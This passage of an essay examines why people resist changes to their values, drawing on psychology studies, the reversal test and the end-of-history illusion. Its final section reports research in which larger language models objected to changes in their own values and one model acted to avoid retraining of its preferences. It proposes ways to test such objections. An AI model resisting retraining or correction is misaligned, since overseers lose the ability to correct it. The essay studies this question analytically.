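The argument for keeping one's present preferences doesn't easily explain this reluctance. A woman who values kindness would expect a slightly kinder self to do more of what she now approves of, so by her present preferences she should welcome the drug. If she declines anyway, she may want her kindness to be her own work, or she may dislike the idea of a drug changing her so deeply.

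The participants' moral views didn't explain their willingness to take a drug either. People who found a drug morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised, but no more willing to take it. So we can't assume that someone who says she wouldn't take a drug thinks nobody should.

Changing the wording of an advertisement also removed the reluctance. When the advertisement said the drug would enable a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested, and they no longer preferred drugs for the less fundamental traits. Perhaps they took the slogan to mean that the drug would leave their preferences alone and remove an obstacle, as a cure for craving would for the unwilling addict. Or perhaps they had no settled view about an imaginary drug and formed one from the slogan. In that case, what people say about hypothetical drugs is weak evidence of whether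 they would take real ones.

### Whether people want to be more moral

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, without mentioning drugs. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well what changes they would like to see in them. Both groups were less interested in changing honesty, compassion and fairness than in changing anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was still true after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait people already had.

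*When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that 48% of one group of participants put becoming less anxious among their top three goals, and 44% put becoming less depressed. Only 9% chose becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general.

The participants' friends had the same priorities for them, though friends have less reason to feel that their own identity is at stake. This is some evidence against the idea that people protect their moral character because it is close to who they are. According to Reynolds, the friends seemed to choose whatever would make the person's life happier. The researchers suspect that self-interest explains part of what the participants wanted for themselves.

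Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, tested this by asking 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 character strengths, such as kindness, bravery and self-regulation. They too found that people were less keen to change traits more strongly linked to morality. But when they considered several explanations together, only a trait's link to well-being predicted the wish to change it in both samples. In the English-speaking sample, they also asked how much each strength contributes to happiness, and the answers were the best predictor.

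Some of the German speakers went on to receive training in the strengths they most wanted to change, so their choices had consequences beyond the questionnaire. Among them, 16% picked self-regulation and 14% zest, while 1% picked kindness and fewer than 1% fairness. If they had chosen evenly, about 4% would have picked each strength. But they had signed up for a programme that promised to make them happier, so it isn't surprising that they favoured strengths they might expect to do that.

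People seem to want the changes that they expect to make them happier, which might encourage the doctor. But nobody in these studies had to give up a value to become happier. Very few people said they wanted to be less kind or less honest, though they could have. The vegetarian could want to be less anxious for the same reason as everybody else and still refuse the doctor's pill.

### The reversal test

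Someone who wants to be neither more nor less honest seems to think she is already exactly as honest as she should be. That would be a remarkable coincidence. Her reluctance to change may be a sign of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias. If a person thinks it would be bad to increase something, we ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is better than the amounts on either side. If she can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

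Suppose a man's liking for olives is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. He turns down a pill that would raise it to 6 and another that would lower it to 0. He has no view about how much anybody ought to like olives, and he values his liking only for the pleasure it gives him, which would increase if he liked them more. Unless olives are expensive or the pills worry him, he has no reason to stay at 2, and he is probably just used to it.

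Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, which addresses the worry that any interference is risky. Suppose the man has to take a medicine that would reduce his liking for olives to 0, and he takes a pill to keep it at 2. A year later he stops taking the medicine, and his liking will rise to 4 unless he takes a second pill to keep it at 2. If he wouldn't bother with the second pill, he seems to think that 4 is at least as good as 2. In that case he had a reason to raise his liking in the first place, if he could do it safely.

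The vegetarian also fails the simple test, but she needn't be biased. Let *w* be how much she cares about cattle, and let *x* be the effort she spends on sparing them. If her concern is *w*, she will choose the *x* that maximises

*wx* − *x*²/2

The first term is the good that she thinks her effort does, and the second is what it costs her in time, money and awkward dinners. The best choice is *x* = *w*. Now suppose that her present concern is 6. If a pill changed it to *w*, she would go on to choose an effort of *w*, and by her present ranking the result would be worth

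6*w* − *w*²/2 = 18 − (*w* − 6)²/2

This is highest when *w* is 6. If the pill lowered her concern to 4 or raised it to 8, the result would be worth 16. At 4 she would do too little for the cattle, and at 8 she would neglect her friends and her job for a gain that she doesn't now think is worth it. She can therefore explain why her present level of concern is better than a lower or higher one. The same is usually true of anyone whose preference is unconditional.

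It isn't a coincidence, then, but it doesn't prove that 6 is the right amount. The reversal test is still useful against the vegetarian if she admits doubts, for example if she thinks that most people care too little about animals and that she is probably no exception. She would then have a reason to accept more concern, and refusing it would be odd. On average, Gander and Wagner's participants did want to be somewhat kinder and fairer, but they wanted other things more.

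Felipe De Brigard (2010) applied a similar reversal to Nozick's experience machine, which offers people a life of artificial experiences. He asked people to imagine learning that they were already living such a life, and gave them the chance to leave. People who refuse the original machine only because they want contact with reality should want to leave this one, but many chose to stay. So people's usual reluctance to connect may come at least partly from a wish to keep the life they have. That wish needn't be a bias. People who had spent years in the machine would have come to love the people they thought they had met there, and they might want to stay for the same reason that Arneson wouldn't trade Sam for a life of reading.

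### Three reasons that look alike

Someone who turns down a pill may be attached to her present values, afraid of the pill, or simply used to being as she is. Any of these reasons would lead her to refuse, so an experimenter would have to vary the offer to tell them apart. Suppose that each of three people has only one of these reasons, and that the last two offers in the table are cheap and pleasant.

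| Offer | Attached to her values | Afraid of pills | Used to being as she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pill that ends her concern for cattle | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A year on a farm that would end it | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| A cookery course that would make her like olives | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

None of the studies above separates all three explanations. Riis and colleagues varied the trait and the slogan, but every offer was a drug. Sun and Goodwin's survey and Gander and Wagner's training involved no drugs, so a fear of pills can't be why people showed less interest in moral traits. But both studies were about improvements, and people have little reason to defend their values against those. De Brigard varied the starting point, which is a good way to test for habit, but the machine changes what people experience, not their preferences.

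People will often have all three reasons at once, in proportions that may differ from one offer to the next. The vegetarian may be a little afraid of the pill and quite used to her diet, but refuse mainly for the sake of the cattle. An experimenter could ask her for her reasons, but Riis and colleagues' work with slogans suggests that her answer might depend on how he described the pill.

### Whether people see a change coming

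The people in these studies knew what change they were being offered. Most preference changes happen unannounced, so it also matters whether people anticipate them.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them from the website of a French television programme about happiness. They asked some people how much they had changed over the past ten years and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. This was true of their personalities, their values, and their tastes in things such as music, food and holidays.

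In one of the experiments, 170 people said what they would pay for a concert. Some were asked what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and their average answer was $129. Others were asked what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week, and their average was $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. A wish to hear a band is usually conditional on persistence, so a ticket is worth less the more likely the buyer is to go off the music. But the payments were hypothetical, and some of the old favourites may have got worse.

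Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of what they used to be like. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between their two sets of scores was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. For the French participants, the agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered scores, but 0.65 between present and predicted scores. So the French participants seem to have remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

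The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem, which Berreby explained in a column for Big Think. A person can expect to change a great deal without being able to say how. Suppose each of her five favourite things, such as her favourite food and hobby, has a 40% chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess for each one is that it will stay the same, so she will predict no changes. Yet she should expect two on average, and if the five are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one.

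The same thing happens with a personality scale. A woman who is now at 4 for sociability may think she is equally likely to end up at 3 or at 5. If she has to give one number, she will say 4. She has then predicted no change, although she is certain to change by 1. If *c* is her present score and *X* her future score, then

|E(*X*) − *c*| ≤ E|*X* − *c*|

Her prediction gives the left-hand side, and people who look back on ten years of change give the right-hand side. The left will usually be smaller even if nobody has made a mistake. This also undermines the comparison between 0.65 and 0.52, since a best guess will stay closer to the present score than the actual future score does.

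A detail in the paper's supplement fits this explanation. People answered the questions about their favourite things on a scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. Quoidbach and colleagues then reduced the answers to "same" or "different". The effect was about a third as large on the original scale as on the reduced one.

But the effect didn't vanish, and one of their follow-up studies avoids most of the problem. They asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, without asking in what direction. People still predicted less change than older people reported. This is reasonable evidence of an illusion, though it depends on people's memories and how they interpreted the question.

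Researchers have since followed the same people for longer. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of 2,390 Americans, about nine years apart. At the second survey, people rated their lives 7.98 out of 10 on average and expected a rating of 8.20 in ten years. At the third, their average rating was 7.94. Younger people had overestimated their future ratings, while older people had underestimated theirs. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people had either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

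Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same surveys. Average life satisfaction can stay the same while individual people's satisfaction rises and falls. When they measured how much each person's satisfaction had changed, they found that it had changed more than people predicted. Harris and Busseri's own count is consistent with this, since 36% of people had expected too little change and 26% too much. In a reply, Harris and Busseri asked instead whether people overestimate or underestimate how satisfied they will be, which is a different measurement.

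Ellenberg's problem affects the reanalysis too. Someone at 8 who thinks she could as easily go up as down will predict an 8, and any change will look like one she failed to foresee. So neither team's figures show that people are wrong about how changeable they are.

A newer study avoids the problem by asking about people in general. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 American adults rated how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought that the five main personality traits changed less than nearly all the other characteristics. Wright and colleagues then analysed eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and expressed each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Over those 75 years, average extraversion fell by 0.78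 of a standard deviation and average self-esteem rose by only 0.22, but the participants had thought that self-esteem changed more.

This is good evidence that people are wrong about which characteristics are stable. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular person will be surprised by their own future, and it doesn't cover tastes or moral values. The change in extraversion is also only about 0.1 of a standard deviation per decade, so a young adult who expects to be about as outgoing in ten years as she is now will often be nearly right. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that people aged 18 to 40 expected no further change in their extraversion or openness, and noted that this matches the usual course of development quite well.

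If people do expect too little change, few of them will guard against it as Parfit's young nobleman did.

### What language models say about changes to their values

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Its developers then train it further to behave as they want, which can change what it tends to choose. Researchers can therefore ask a model about such changes, much as the doctor asked the vegetarian.

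In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and his co-authors had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Some of the outcomes were changes to the model's own values, and larger models tended to be more opposed to these than smaller ones. The models were those available by early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones.

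This is roughly what we would expect from the argument for goal preservation if larger models are better at foreseeing the effects of a change. But people have written many stories in which someone refuses to let others alter his mind, and a larger model may simply be better at producing what such a character would choose. Developers also train models to talk about themselves in certain ways, so an objection may reflect that training more than a preference the model would act on.

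To find out whether a model's objections predict its behaviour, researchers would have to compare the two. Suppose a model objects to 50 possible changes and not to another 50, and researchers then check whether its behaviour in other tasks favours keeping things as they are. If it does in 30 of the first 50 cases and 28 of the rest, the objections are almost useless as a predictor, whereas 45 and 5 would make them a good one. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in December 2024 that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, sometimes acted to avoid having its preferences retrained. That is evidence about behaviour, but it comes from one model in an artificial setting, and it doesn't show that the answers in *Utility Engineering* predict what the models in that paper would do.

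The three reasons for refusing are also hard to separate in language models. A model has no body for a drug to harm, but it has learned from people who worry about drugs and surgery, and it may repeat their objections. It could help to question a model before and after its developers change one of its preferences, say from short answers to long ones. If it objects to the change beforehand and then objects to changing back, its objections follow whatever preference it has at the time. If it still argues for short answers while giving long ones, it is probably repeating something it learned to say.
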